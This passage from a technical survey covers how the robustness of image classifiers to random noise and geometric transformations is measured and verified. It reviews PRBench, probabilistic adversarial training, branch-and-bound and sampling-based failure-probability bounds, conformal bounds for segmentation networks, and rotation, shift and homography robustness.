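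Wang and colleagues respond by taking the lowest probability over a set of distributions. They prove that the result lies between worst-case robustness and robustness to any single distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution on the ball, one of them always produces the most damaging perturbation, so the measure reduces to worst-case robustness. In practice, they train a small network to generate harmful noise from a mixture of Gaussians. For the ResNet-18 above, this lowered the estimate from 99.30% to between 86.51% and 95.01%, depending on whether the noise could vary with the image, its label or both.

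These estimates are not guaranteed lower bounds, since the search may miss worse noise, and the results suggest that it did. The paper proves that noise that can adapt to the image can do at least as much damage as noise that cannot, yet the estimate was higher for adaptive noise (95.01%) than for noise that ignored the image (91.10%).

Finally, rare failures add up. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million a day. If each frame fails independently with probability 6 in 100 million, the camera fails about once a week. At $\kappa=0.01$, the strictest tolerance that Robey and colleagues tested, it could fail 26,000 times a day. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replies that many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. This is reasonable if $\kappa$ reflects how often people will use the system. Allowing one failed frame per camera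 per year would require a $\kappa$ of about one in a billion. The experiments in *PRBench* use tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%.

### Does adversarial training also protect against noise?

PRBench, released in November 2025, compares 13 training methods on 229 networks, covering seven image datasets and ten architectures with up to 307 million parameters. It measures accuracy, resistance to attacks and probabilistic robustness. To measure probabilistic robustness, it draws 100 random perturbations per image and scores only the images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

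The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of size 0.03, or about 8/255. The last column is the first multiplied by the third. It gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under at least 99% of the noise.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Robust to 99% of noise, among correctly classified images (%) | The same, among all images (%) |
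|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| On uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.02 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91 | 0.00 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial, standard (PGD) | 83.83 | 49.18 | 98.01 | 82.2 |
| Adversarial, variant (KL-PGD) | 87.55 | 47.06 | 98.14 | 85.9 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35 | 47.39 | 98.24 | 84.8 |

KL-PGD trains on images altered to change the predicted probabilities as much as possible. AT-PR searches for an adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples, which makes it the slowest method in the table.

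Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", while training for probabilistic robustness does not provide resistance to attacks. The table clearly supports the second claim, but the first depends on whether misclassified images are counted. Adversarially trained networks are the most robust to noise on the images they classify correctly, but networks trained with added uniform noise do best across all images because they lose so little accuracy. The difference is larger for the biggest network, a vision transformer, which is robust to noise on 96.0% of all images after training on noise and 86.5% after standard adversarial training.

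Under stronger noise, adversarial training does better than training on random noise, whether or not the results are adjusted for accuracy. With noise of size 0.12, the standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept the right class for 94.85% of perturbations on average, compared with 70.48% for the one trained on uniform noise. After adjusting for accuracy, the figures are about 80% and 66%. Adversarial training also depends less on knowing the type of noise in advance. Under Gaussian noise of the same size, it achieved 91.54%, compared with 70.46% for a network trained on Gaussian noise.

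PRBench also criticises Robey and colleagues for their choice of denominator, because their code includes images that the network misclassifies from the start. It argues that being consistently wrong is not a useful kind of robustness. However, the formula published by Robey and colleagues compares each prediction with the true label, so it would count a consistently misclassified image as a failure. A user who cares about how often the system is right under noise needs the score that includes every image.

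The PRBench scores are estimates, not certificates. An image meets the 99% requirement if at most one of its 100 samples fails, and an image with a true failure probability of 2% would pass this test about 40% of the time. The paper hypothesizes that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use, and leaves this for others to test.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

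In September 2026, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, proposed a method that starts from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Their theorem is written in terms of entropies and the divergence between two distributions, but these terms cancel and leave a simple argument. The usual training loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. A misclassified input has $p\le 1/2$, so its loss is at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If failures are common, the average loss must therefore be high, and Markov's inequality makes this exact:

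$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\;\le\;\frac{\text{average loss under the noise}}{\ln 2}.$$

For example, an average loss of 0.0069 implies a failure probability of at most 1%. However, estimating the average loss from samples gives only a statistical guarantee.

Minimising this bound directly would amount to training on random noise. The proposed method instead generates altered images that are both close to the original and likely to be misclassified, then gives slightly less weight to those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it raised average probabilistic robustness over standard adversarial training from 95.26% to 95.53% at a noise scale of 0.1, and from 77.03% to 80.62% at 0.2. Accuracy under attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset with a wider network, average probabilistic robustness at 0.2 rose from 58.99% to 67.12%, but MART, an older adversarial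 method, reached 66.51%. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on random noise, a simple method that did well in PRBench when all images were counted.

It is also unclear how much the weighting contributes. Removing it lowered the wider network's CIFAR-100 score from 67.12% to 63.98%, but barely changed ResNet-18's, from 59.78% to 59.83%. The weight is proportional to $e^{-\beta\cdot\text{loss}}$, and the paper gives $\beta=0.001$ as an example. At that value, an image with a loss of 10 receives 99% of the weight of an image with no loss.

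## Computing and estimating the probability of failure

A verifier can bound how often a network fails under random noise by proving how the network behaves on whole regions of inputs and computing how probable those regions are. These bounds hold with certainty, but the proofs become harder as networks and inputs grow. Another method is to run the network on random inputs and derive a statistical guarantee, which requires many runs when failures are rare.

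### From a linear bound to a probability

Bound propagation often yields a linear function that never exceeds the margin. Suppose that for every perturbation $\delta$ in the ball around $x_0$,

$$m(x_0+\delta)\;\ge\;a\cdot\delta+b.$$

The network can then fail only where $a\cdot\delta+b\le 0$. These perturbations form a half-space (everything on one side of a plane), whose probability is much easier to compute than that of the true failure region. *PROVEN* uses this to turn an ordinary verifier's output into a bound on the failure probability.

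If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, $a\cdot\delta$ is also Gaussian, and the half-space has probability $\Phi\big(-b/(\sigma\|a\|_2)\big)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\|a\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For independent noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ with mean zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

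$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{b^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|a\|_2^2}\Big)\qquad\text{for } b>0.$$

A tolerance of $\kappa$ therefore requires $b\ge\varepsilon\|a\|_2\sqrt{2\ln(1/\kappa)}$, whereas a proof of local robustness requires $b>\varepsilon\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If all 3,072 weights of a small colour image have the same size, $\|a\|_1$ is 55 times $\|a\|_2$. At $\kappa=0.0001$ the square root is 4.3, so the minimum $b$ for the probabilistic certificate is about 13 times smaller than for the proof of local robustness.

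The certified distances in *PROVEN* grew by at most 78.9%, much less than this. One reason is that the linear bound has to hold throughout the ball, and a larger ball leaves more ReLUs undecided, which loosens the bound. Hoeffding's inequality also ignores the variance of the noise. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), which compares a network with its compressed version, instead uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance.

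The bounds from a single pass can be loose. In the version of the two-input network where class B always scores 1.9, one pass places the failure probability between 5% and 23.3%, while the true value is 5.125%. The upper figure is the fraction of the unit square where the straight-line bound $y\le 1.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.5$ exceeds 1.9. Replacing the undecided ReLU with its own input gives the lower bound $y\ge 2x_1$, which exceeds 1.9 on 5% of the square.

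Semidefinite programming relaxes the problem differently. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $r$ satisfies $r\ge0$, $r\ge z$ and $r(r-z)=0$. The solver replaces the products with entries of a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, which keeps the problem convex. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, so memory runs out quickly. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) tested a 2019 method of this kind by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas. It confirmed none of 49 true properties of toy networks, and it ran out of memory on every classifier of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs.

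### Adding up boxes

Branch and bound can tighten these bounds as far as time allows. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, apply it to the input space in an algorithm called PV. To bound the probability that a property holds, PV proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a single box that contains all inputs, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
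2. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bound the network's output on each.
3. If the property holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it fails throughout, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. Cut each remaining box in two and return to step 2.

The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the algorithm. They converge on the true probability as long as the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs has probability zero. For PV to determine whether the true probability exceeds a threshold, the probability must also differ from the threshold. If they are equal, the bounds converge on the threshold without ever showing whether the probability exceeds it.

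PV uses boxes because their probabilities are easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, a box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its sides. Mixtures of distributions and Bayesian networks also work, and a linear layer placed in front of the neural network can turn independent Gaussian noise into correlated noise. The implementation does not account for rounding errors in these calculations, so its results are certain only if the arithmetic is exact.

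A box that straddles the boundary stays undecided. If we divide the unit square of the small example into 1,024 equal squares, interval arithmetic shows that 33 of them fail and leaves 64 undecided. This puts the failure probability between 3.2% and 9.5%. Smaller boxes would narrow the gap, but the number needed to cover a boundary grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With boxes of side 1/32, a flat boundary crosses about 32 of them in two dimensions, a million in five and a trillion in nine.

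Boetius and colleagues used PV to measure how often three ACAS Xu networks violate a safety rule when their five inputs are uniformly distributed. They ran PV on a desktop processor without a GPU. An earlier tool, ProVe_SLR, computed the exact values on more powerful hardware.

| | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV's bounds after 10 s | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
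| PV's bounds after 1 min | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| PV's bounds after 1 h | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact value | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

For network 4,3, increasing the running time 360-fold, from ten seconds to an hour, shrank the gap only by a factor of about four. PV is faster when few inputs vary. In a robustness test that changed two of the five inputs, it took 21 seconds per problem on average, compared with 33 minutes reported for the earlier tool SpaceScanner.

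The number of inputs affected PV's running time more than the number of neurons did. On a group fairness benchmark based on US census data, PV finished within 30 minutes with seven variables but took more than an hour with eight. With four variables, it took similar amounts of time on networks of 10 to 10,000 neurons. But the larger networks performed no better, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated.

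### Choosing better cuts

Cutting boxes in half wastes effort on regions far from the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to decide where to cut. They take the undecided box with the highest probability, run the network on points inside it and, if some are safe and others unsafe, keep mainly those near the boundary. They then fit a regression tree, which divides the box into smaller boxes, or "probabilistic hulls", so that points in the same hull have similar outputs. They use a bound propagation tool to try to prove each hull safe or unsafe. The final bounds are correct even if an unlucky sample leads to poor cuts.

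On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, which follows sets of inputs through a ReLU network, left between 4.6% and 12.0% undecided after 145 to 747 seconds, but it ran on a CPU while the new method used a GPU. Simple branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine, but the version tested always cuts the longest side instead of using PV's better rule for choosing cuts. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on one of the nine networks.

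A controller that lands a simulated rocket, with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, was already difficult, and the undecided share ranged from 8% to 65% across four problems. Both methods ignored regions whose probability was below one in a thousand, which saved time but left the bounds wider. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes in their method still grows exponentially.

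### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Verifiers of local robustness handle large inputs by splitting ReLUs, which also works for computing probabilities. One split is enough in the small example because it makes $y$ linear on each half of the square. Adding the areas where $y$ exceeds 1.9 gives exactly 5.125%, whereas using 1,024 squares left a gap of six percentage points.

Wang and Tsiotras extend this to deeper networks. Their method, BaB-prob, divides the problem into cases that each fix the states of some ReLUs, and it approximates both these conditions and the final output with linear bounds. Replacing every condition with a stricter linear one gives a region inside the true one, so its probability is a lower bound, while looser conditions give an upper bound. The method repeatedly splits the case with the widest gap between its bounds. It must finish, because a network has a finite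 number of ReLUs and the bounds are exact once all their states are fixed.

They developed two rules for choosing the next ReLU to split. One goes through the layers in order, so the conditions it adds are always exactly linear, and it worked better on most fully connected networks. The other gives priority to ReLUs whose splitting should improve the output bound most, and it usually worked better on convolutional networks.

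In their tests, each method had 120 seconds to determine whether the network satisfied a specification with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise. For the image classifiers they trained themselves, the specification involved only one other class, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved, using the better of the two rules for BaB-prob.

| Network | Inputs | *PROVEN* | PV | BaB-prob |
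|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10 | 92 | 48 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 35 | 42 | 99.8 |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23 | 23 | 100 |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7 | 7 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100, medium-sized networks | 3,072 | 49 | 7 | 57 |

PV performs better with five inputs, and BaB-prob performs better with 30 or more. Splitting ReLUs produces regions with slanted sides, and computing their probabilities in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate each probability from 100,000 random draws, so their experiments produce statistical guarantees rather than the certain ones the theory provides. They calculate a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved problems, but they do not correct for the program checking its estimates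 after every split and stopping as soon as they pass.

### Why exact counting is hard

Faster hardware and better cuts help, but no known algorithm can compute exact failure probabilities quickly for all networks. The NP-completeness proof helps show why. It builds networks from logical formulas so that the output reaches a certain total exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. If every input is a fair coin flip, the probability of reaching that total is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. Computing this probability exactly is therefore as hard as counting the satisfying assignments.

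Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy, as with formulas that have only two variables in each clause. Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P. Boetius and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Marzari and colleagues that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in the class. Probabilistic verification includes this problem as a special case, so it is #P-hard. The result concerns exact values in the worst case, so it does not rule out useful bounds for particular networks or estimates from random sampling.

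### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a network withstands all of $n$ independent random perturbations. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is

$$(1-p)^n\;\le\;e^{-np}.$$

This is at most $\alpha$ whenever $p\ge\ln(1/\alpha)/n$. We can therefore conclude, with confidence $1-\alpha$, that

$$p\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

With no failures in 10,000 samples and $\alpha=0.001$, the bound is 6.9/10,000, or about 0.0007. One failure would raise it to about 0.0009.

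The confidence describes how the procedure performs over many uses. Among networks that fail more often than the bound allows, at most one in a thousand will pass by luck. The samples must be independent draws from the stated noise distribution, and the tester must fix their number in advance, because drawing new batches until one contains no failures would eventually certify almost any network.

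Testing many images requires a similar correction. If each of 10,000 certificates has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, up to ten will be wrong on average. Dividing $\alpha$ by 10,000 gives 99.9% confidence that all of them are correct. This raises $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from 6.9 to 16.1, so each image needs 2.3 times as many samples.

The formula contains neither the number of inputs nor the size of the network. It only requires running the network, so it also applies to a commercial model with secret weights. The number of samples needed depends mainly on the failure rate one wants to rule out. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a network fails less than once in a billion perturbations takes 6.9 billion samples without a failure. At 10,000 images per second, testing one input this way takes eight days.

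### Reaching one in a billion by multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting estimates very small probabilities by treating a rare event as a chain of more common ones. Let $s(x)$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so that the network fails when $s(x)>0$. For increasing levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$, the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities, an identity that *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) states in general form:

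$$\Pr[s>0]=\Pr[s>L_1]\times\Pr[s>L_2\mid s>L_1]\times\dots\times\Pr[s>0\mid s>L_{K-1}].$$

If each factor is 0.1, nine of them make one in a billion, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate each. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies an adaptive version to neural networks, which chooses the levels as it goes. With 1,000 points and a survival share of one tenth, it works like this:

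1. Draw 1,000 perturbations from the noise distribution and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set the level so that the 100 points with the highest $s$ lie above it. The first factor is 0.1.
3. Discard the other 900 points and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps. For uniform noise, accept a step if the point stays inside the ball and above the level, and otherwise leave the point where it is. Other distributions need the general Metropolis–Hastings rule, which sometimes rejects steps towards less likely perturbations.
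5. Choose a new level from these points and repeat. When the level would pass zero, set it to zero, take the share of points above it as the last factor and multiply all the factors together.

The random steps are necessary because copies alone add no information. The steps spread the points over the region above the current level, roughly as fresh draws would. With 100 steps per point, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 800,000 runs of the network instead of billions. The user sets a minimum probability at which the algorithm stops, since it would otherwise never finish on a network that cannot fail.

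The error control is weaker than for a sample of independent points. If the points at every level were independent, the standard error of the estimate in this example would be about 28% of its value, small enough to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a hundred million. Theory supports such figures as the number of points tends to infinity, but a finite run gives no bound on the failure probability with a stated confidence, because neighbouring points are correlated and may not have spread out enough.

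The most serious danger is an isolated pocket of failures surrounded by inputs on which the network is very confident. No surviving samples end up near such a pocket, so the method may estimate a probability far below the true one. The hardness result suggests that no sampling method can avoid this in general, because a method that could always quickly distinguish a failure probability of zero from one of $2^{-n}$ could also quickly determine whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. When the method reaches level zero, however, the points it has found are real failures, and each one disproves local robustness.

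### Conformal bounds for networks with millions of outputs

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, for example "road" or "pedestrian". Certifying each pixel separately and combining the results weakens the guarantee, because the allowed errors add up over hundreds of thousands of pixels. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) instead makes one statement about all the pixels. It uses conformal inference, a method for predicting the range of a new observation from earlier ones.

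The basic version reduces every output to a single number:

1. Run the network on some random perturbations of one image. For each output score, record the average and the largest deviation from it.
2. Run the network on $m$ fresh perturbations. For each one, divide every score's deviation from the average by the corresponding largest deviation in step 1, and keep the largest of these ratios.
3. Sort the $m$ ratios and choose one near the top, for example the second largest.
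4. Multiply the deviations from step 1 by this ratio. The result is an interval for every score.
5. Mark a pixel as robust if the interval of its predicted class lies entirely above the intervals of all other classes. If no class is clearly ahead, mark it as unknown.

A new perturbation counts as an exception if any score leaves its interval, so the guarantee covers all the pixels jointly without adding up errors. If $\epsilon$ is the permitted share of exceptions and the chosen ratio is the $\ell$-th smallest, the confidence is one minus the probability that at most $m-\ell$ of $m$ independent events occur, each with probability $\epsilon$. With $m=8{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and the second-largest ratio, the confidence is 99.7%. Choosing the largest ratio gives $1-(1-\epsilon)^m$, the same calculation as for a clean sample.

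Independent intervals describe millions of related outputs only loosely. The improved version therefore takes 4,000 sample outputs, compresses them to fewer dimensions and forms their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. It replaces each new output with the nearest point in this hull and applies the conformal method only to the difference between the two, which is usually small. The final region is the hull enlarged by the bound on this difference.

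| Images | Parameters | Perturbations covered | Confidence | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.8 min |
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.6 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 99% | 99.7% | 3.5 min |

The last row uses the basic version. On the first three networks, α,β-CROWN and another verifier of worst-case properties, NNV, ran out of memory.

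For the CamVid network, the guarantee means that, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution around this image do not change the label of any pixel marked robust. It does not cover other images, other noise distributions, perturbations chosen by an attacker, or pixels marked unknown. The confidence applies to each image separately, so the expected number of false guarantees across the 200 test images is at most 0.6.

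The bounds seem conservative in practice. When Hashemi and colleagues drew a million further perturbations of one street scene, about three fell outside the computed intervals, although the guarantee allowed a thousand. The range of observed scores was about half as wide as the intervals.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared their method with randomised smoothing on the Cityscapes network. At the largest radius, their method left 0.08% of pixels undecided, while two smoothing methods left 28% and 39%. Much of this difference arises because the methods guarantee different properties. Smoothing covers every perturbation within the radius, including the most damaging one, but its guarantee applies to a vote over noisy copies of the image, not to the original network.

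A simpler test would give a similar guarantee for robustness alone. One could use some perturbations to choose the pixels whose labels never change, fix that set, and count how many of 8,000 fresh perturbations change any label in it. If none do, the zero-failure bound gives 99.9% coverage with more than 99.9% confidence. The conformal method also bounds the scores, so it can support other statements about the output.

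### Choosing between proofs and samples

| Method | Size reached in the tests above | Requirements | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PROVEN* | 3,072 inputs, about 10,000 neurons | Weights; Gaussian or independent bounded noise | Certain bound, often loose |
| PV | 3,072 inputs, about 10,000 neurons, but few problems solved at that size | Weights; noise for which boxes have a known probability | Certain bounds that converge |
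| Probabilistic hulls | 9 inputs, 300 neurons | Weights; Gaussian noise | Certain bounds that converge |
| BaB-prob | 3,072 inputs, about 10,000 neurons | Weights; noise for which slanted regions have a computable probability | Certain in theory, statistical in the tests |
| Clean sample | No limit in principle | Independent draws; predicted classes | Upper bound with stated confidence |
| Multi-level splitting | No limit in principle | Many network runs; scores | Estimate without a finite-sample guarantee |
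| Conformal bounds | 6.3 million inputs, 66 million parameters | Independent draws; scores | Joint bounds on all outputs with stated confidence |

A sampling method needs only three times as many failure-free samples to reduce the chance of a false conclusion from one in a thousand to one in a billion. This weakens the usual argument for bounds that hold with certainty, which is that safety-critical systems should not depend on a lucky sample.

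At the tolerances in these experiments, it is also hard to do better than sampling. In the BaB-prob tests, the task was to decide whether a network withstands at least 95% of the noise. If none of 180 random perturbations causes a failure, we can conclude with 99.99% confidence that it does, whatever the size of the network. For ACAS Xu network 4,3, PV took an hour to narrow its bounds to an interval 0.63 percentage points wide. Running the network on about 383,000 random inputs gives an interval of the same width with 99.9% confidence, and this takes seconds for a network of 300 neurons.

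Proofs have a clearer advantage when the required failure rate is tiny and the network has a large margin. In the half-space bound, tightening the tolerance from one in ten thousand to one in a billion raises the required $b$ by only 50%, while the number of clean samples needed rises by a factor of 100,000. If the linear bound is tight enough, a verifier can therefore certify a one-in-a-billion failure rate in a fraction of a second. PV and the hull method also produce a list of boxes in which the network is certain to be safe. If a new input falls in one of these boxes, an operator can conclude that the network is safe on that input, even if the assumed noise distribution was wrong.

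## Geometric robustness: rotations, shifts and changes of viewpoint

A network is geometrically robust if its predicted class stays the same for every rotation, shift, scaling or similar transformation in a stated range. When a camera tilts or moves, the content of the image moves too, and almost every pixel takes its value from a different place in the original image. Local and probabilistic robustness instead concern changes to the values of individual pixels.

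### Transforming an image

A geometric transformation consists of a spatial map with a few parameters, an interpolation rule and, if wanted, a change of brightness or contrast. This is the definition that Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) give in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. The computation works backwards from each pixel $(i,j)$ of the new image:

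1. Apply the inverse of the spatial map to find the point of the original image that lands on $(i,j)$.
2. This point usually falls between pixels, so interpolate a value from its neighbours.
3. If wanted, multiply the value by a contrast factor $\psi$ and add a brightness term $\varphi$.

With $T_\kappa$ for the spatial map, $\kappa$ for its parameters and $I$ for the interpolation, the new pixel value is

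$$x'_{i,j}=\psi\,I\big(T_\kappa^{-1}(i,j)\big)+\varphi.$$

For a rotation by $\theta$, with coordinates measured from the centre of the image, the inverse map is $T_\theta^{-1}(i,j)=(i\cos\theta+j\sin\theta,\;-i\sin\theta+j\cos\theta)$. The most common interpolation rule is bilinear, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write as

$$I(u,v)=\sum_{k,l}x_{k,l}\,\max(0,1-|u-k|)\,\max(0,1-|v-l|).$$

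Only the four pixels around the point $(u,v)$ can have a weight above zero. In a 5° rotation, for example, the pixel at (10, 0) takes its value from the point (9.96, −0.87), and 84% of the weight falls on the original pixel at (10, −1).

Let $g(\kappa)$ be the transformed version of $x_0$ and $B$ the permitted range of parameters. The network is geometrically robust at $x_0$ if

$$\forall\kappa\in B:\quad N(g(\kappa))=N(x_0).$$

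$B$ might contain every rotation of up to 5° in either direction, combined with every shift of up to two pixels.

### Why a pixel ball is a poor substitute

A row of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a sharp edge between black and white. Shifting it half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0.5, 1. The third pixel changes by 0.5 because it now takes its value from a point midway between a black and a white pixel. A common perturbation ball for colour photographs lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, so it covers shifts of this edge by only up to about 3% of a pixel.

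A ball of radius 0.5 would contain the shifted image, but most of the other images in it are not shifted versions of the original. If the edge keeps moving right, the third pixel falls from 1 to 0, and then the fourth does the same. Plotted against each other, the two values trace two sides of a square, from (1, 1) to (0, 1) to (0, 0). The smallest box around this path is the whole square. It includes (1, 0), a single white pixel on a black background, which no shift of the edge produces.

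The path also has a sharp corner where the shift reaches one whole pixel. In a full image, every pixel near an edge adds more corners. *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) describes such a family of images as a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. Rotations and shifts have three parameters in total, so the transformed versions of a small colour photograph form a three-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The surface is curved and has many kinks, and a box that encloses it fits very loosely.

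### Where the definition needs care

The definition requires the same class throughout the range, so the range should include only transformations that leave the correct answer unchanged. Half a turn, for example, makes a 6 into a 9. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests models on longer printed strings that read as different strings when upside down. Sometimes the permitted range depends on the question as well as the image. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, point out that turning a photograph should affect the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" but not whether there is a squirrel. There is no exact angle at which a 6 stops being a 6, so someone has to choose a limit, as with $\varepsilon$ in local robustness.

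Shifts also cause a difficulty at the border, because they push some content out of the image and leave a gap on the opposite side. The original image doesn't show what belongs in the gap, so the definition needs a padding rule, such as filling it with black, mirroring the image or wrapping the lost content around. This choice affects the result. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images against small camera turns with black padding, but 42% with mirrored padding. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, avoid padding by moving a 224 by 224 pixel crop within a 256 by 256 photograph. Real content then enters at one side as other content leaves, but this requires a larger image and limits the size of the shift.

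The interpolation rule is also part of the property. Copying the nearest pixel leaves the image unchanged for a shift of 0.4 pixels and moves it by a whole pixel for a shift of 0.6. Bilinear interpolation changes the image continuously but blurs it. For example, two half-pixel shifts turn a row of pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, whereas one whole-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0, 1. A certificate covers the images that the formula produces, which differ slightly from those a moving camera would record.

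Rotations, shifts, scalings and shears within the image plane are all affine maps, but a camera that moves in three dimensions generally produces a different kind of map. For a flat object such as a traffic sign, the map is a homography, which divides by an expression that depends on the position in the image:

$$u=\frac{H_{11}u_0+H_{12}v_0+H_{13}}{H_{31}u_0+H_{32}v_0+H_{33}},$$

with a similar formula for $v$. The division makes the far side of a sign look smaller than the near side. In an affine map the denominator is 1. Suppose that a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns sideways by 1°. By Durand and colleagues' formula, the centre of the image moves by 17.5 pixels, while points 500 pixels to the left and right of it move by about 22. No affine map can do this, because it would move the centre by the average of the two.

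The formula holds for any scene if the camera only turns about its own centre, but if the camera moves, the scene must be roughly flat. Otherwise, nearby objects move further across the image than distant ones and uncover things that the original photograph doesn't show. Objects can also move separately, like the two links of a robot arm. Estornell and colleagues handle this by giving each object its own mask and transformation.

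### Invariance and equivariance

A function $f$ is invariant to a transformation $\tau$ if $f(\tau x)=f(x)$, meaning that transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if $f(\tau x)=\tau f(x)$, meaning that the output transforms in the same way as the input. Geometric robustness is invariance of the predicted class at one image over a limited range of transformations. Invariance would be the wrong requirement for a network that outlines a runway, since the outline should move when the runway does.

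*What DINO saw* (2026) tests equivariance by transforming a photograph, computing its features with DINOv2, a widely used vision network, and then undoing the transformation on the features. If the network were perfectly equivariant, these features would be as useful as those of the original photograph. When the features were used to label regions of a photograph, the score for overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456 after a quarter turn, but only to 0.760 after a shift with wraparound.

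### Networks that are invariant by construction

Some networks are invariant by design, which is a stronger guarantee than a certificate for one image because it covers all inputs without a verifier. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so if the image moves by a whole pixel, the layer's output moves with it. Averaging that output over all positions removes the dependence on position.

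However, most networks also shrink the image as they process it, and this breaks the argument. Keeping every second value of 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, but after a shift by one pixel it gives 1, 1. One remedy, adaptive sampling, uses the values themselves to decide which ones to keep, so that the same values survive a shift. Another is to filter out the fine detail that causes the problem, which makes the network "alias-free". Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, compared the two on an ImageNet classifier:

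| Version | Accuracy (%) | Same class after a random whole-pixel shift (%) | Same class after a random half-pixel shift (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 69 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 487 |

Adaptive sampling guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, but only for whole-pixel shifts. The alias-free design could in theory guarantee this for fractional shifts too, but only with a special activation function. That function made the network much less accurate, so Michaeli and Soudry kept the usual one.

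Both guarantees also assume that content leaving the image on one side reappears on the other, which does not happen with a camera. Shifman and Weiss tested an earlier alias-free network whose predictions never changed under such wrapped shifts. Realistic one-pixel shifts could change its predicted class for about 3% of images. For 10% of images, they could change which other photograph the network's internal representation matched most closely.

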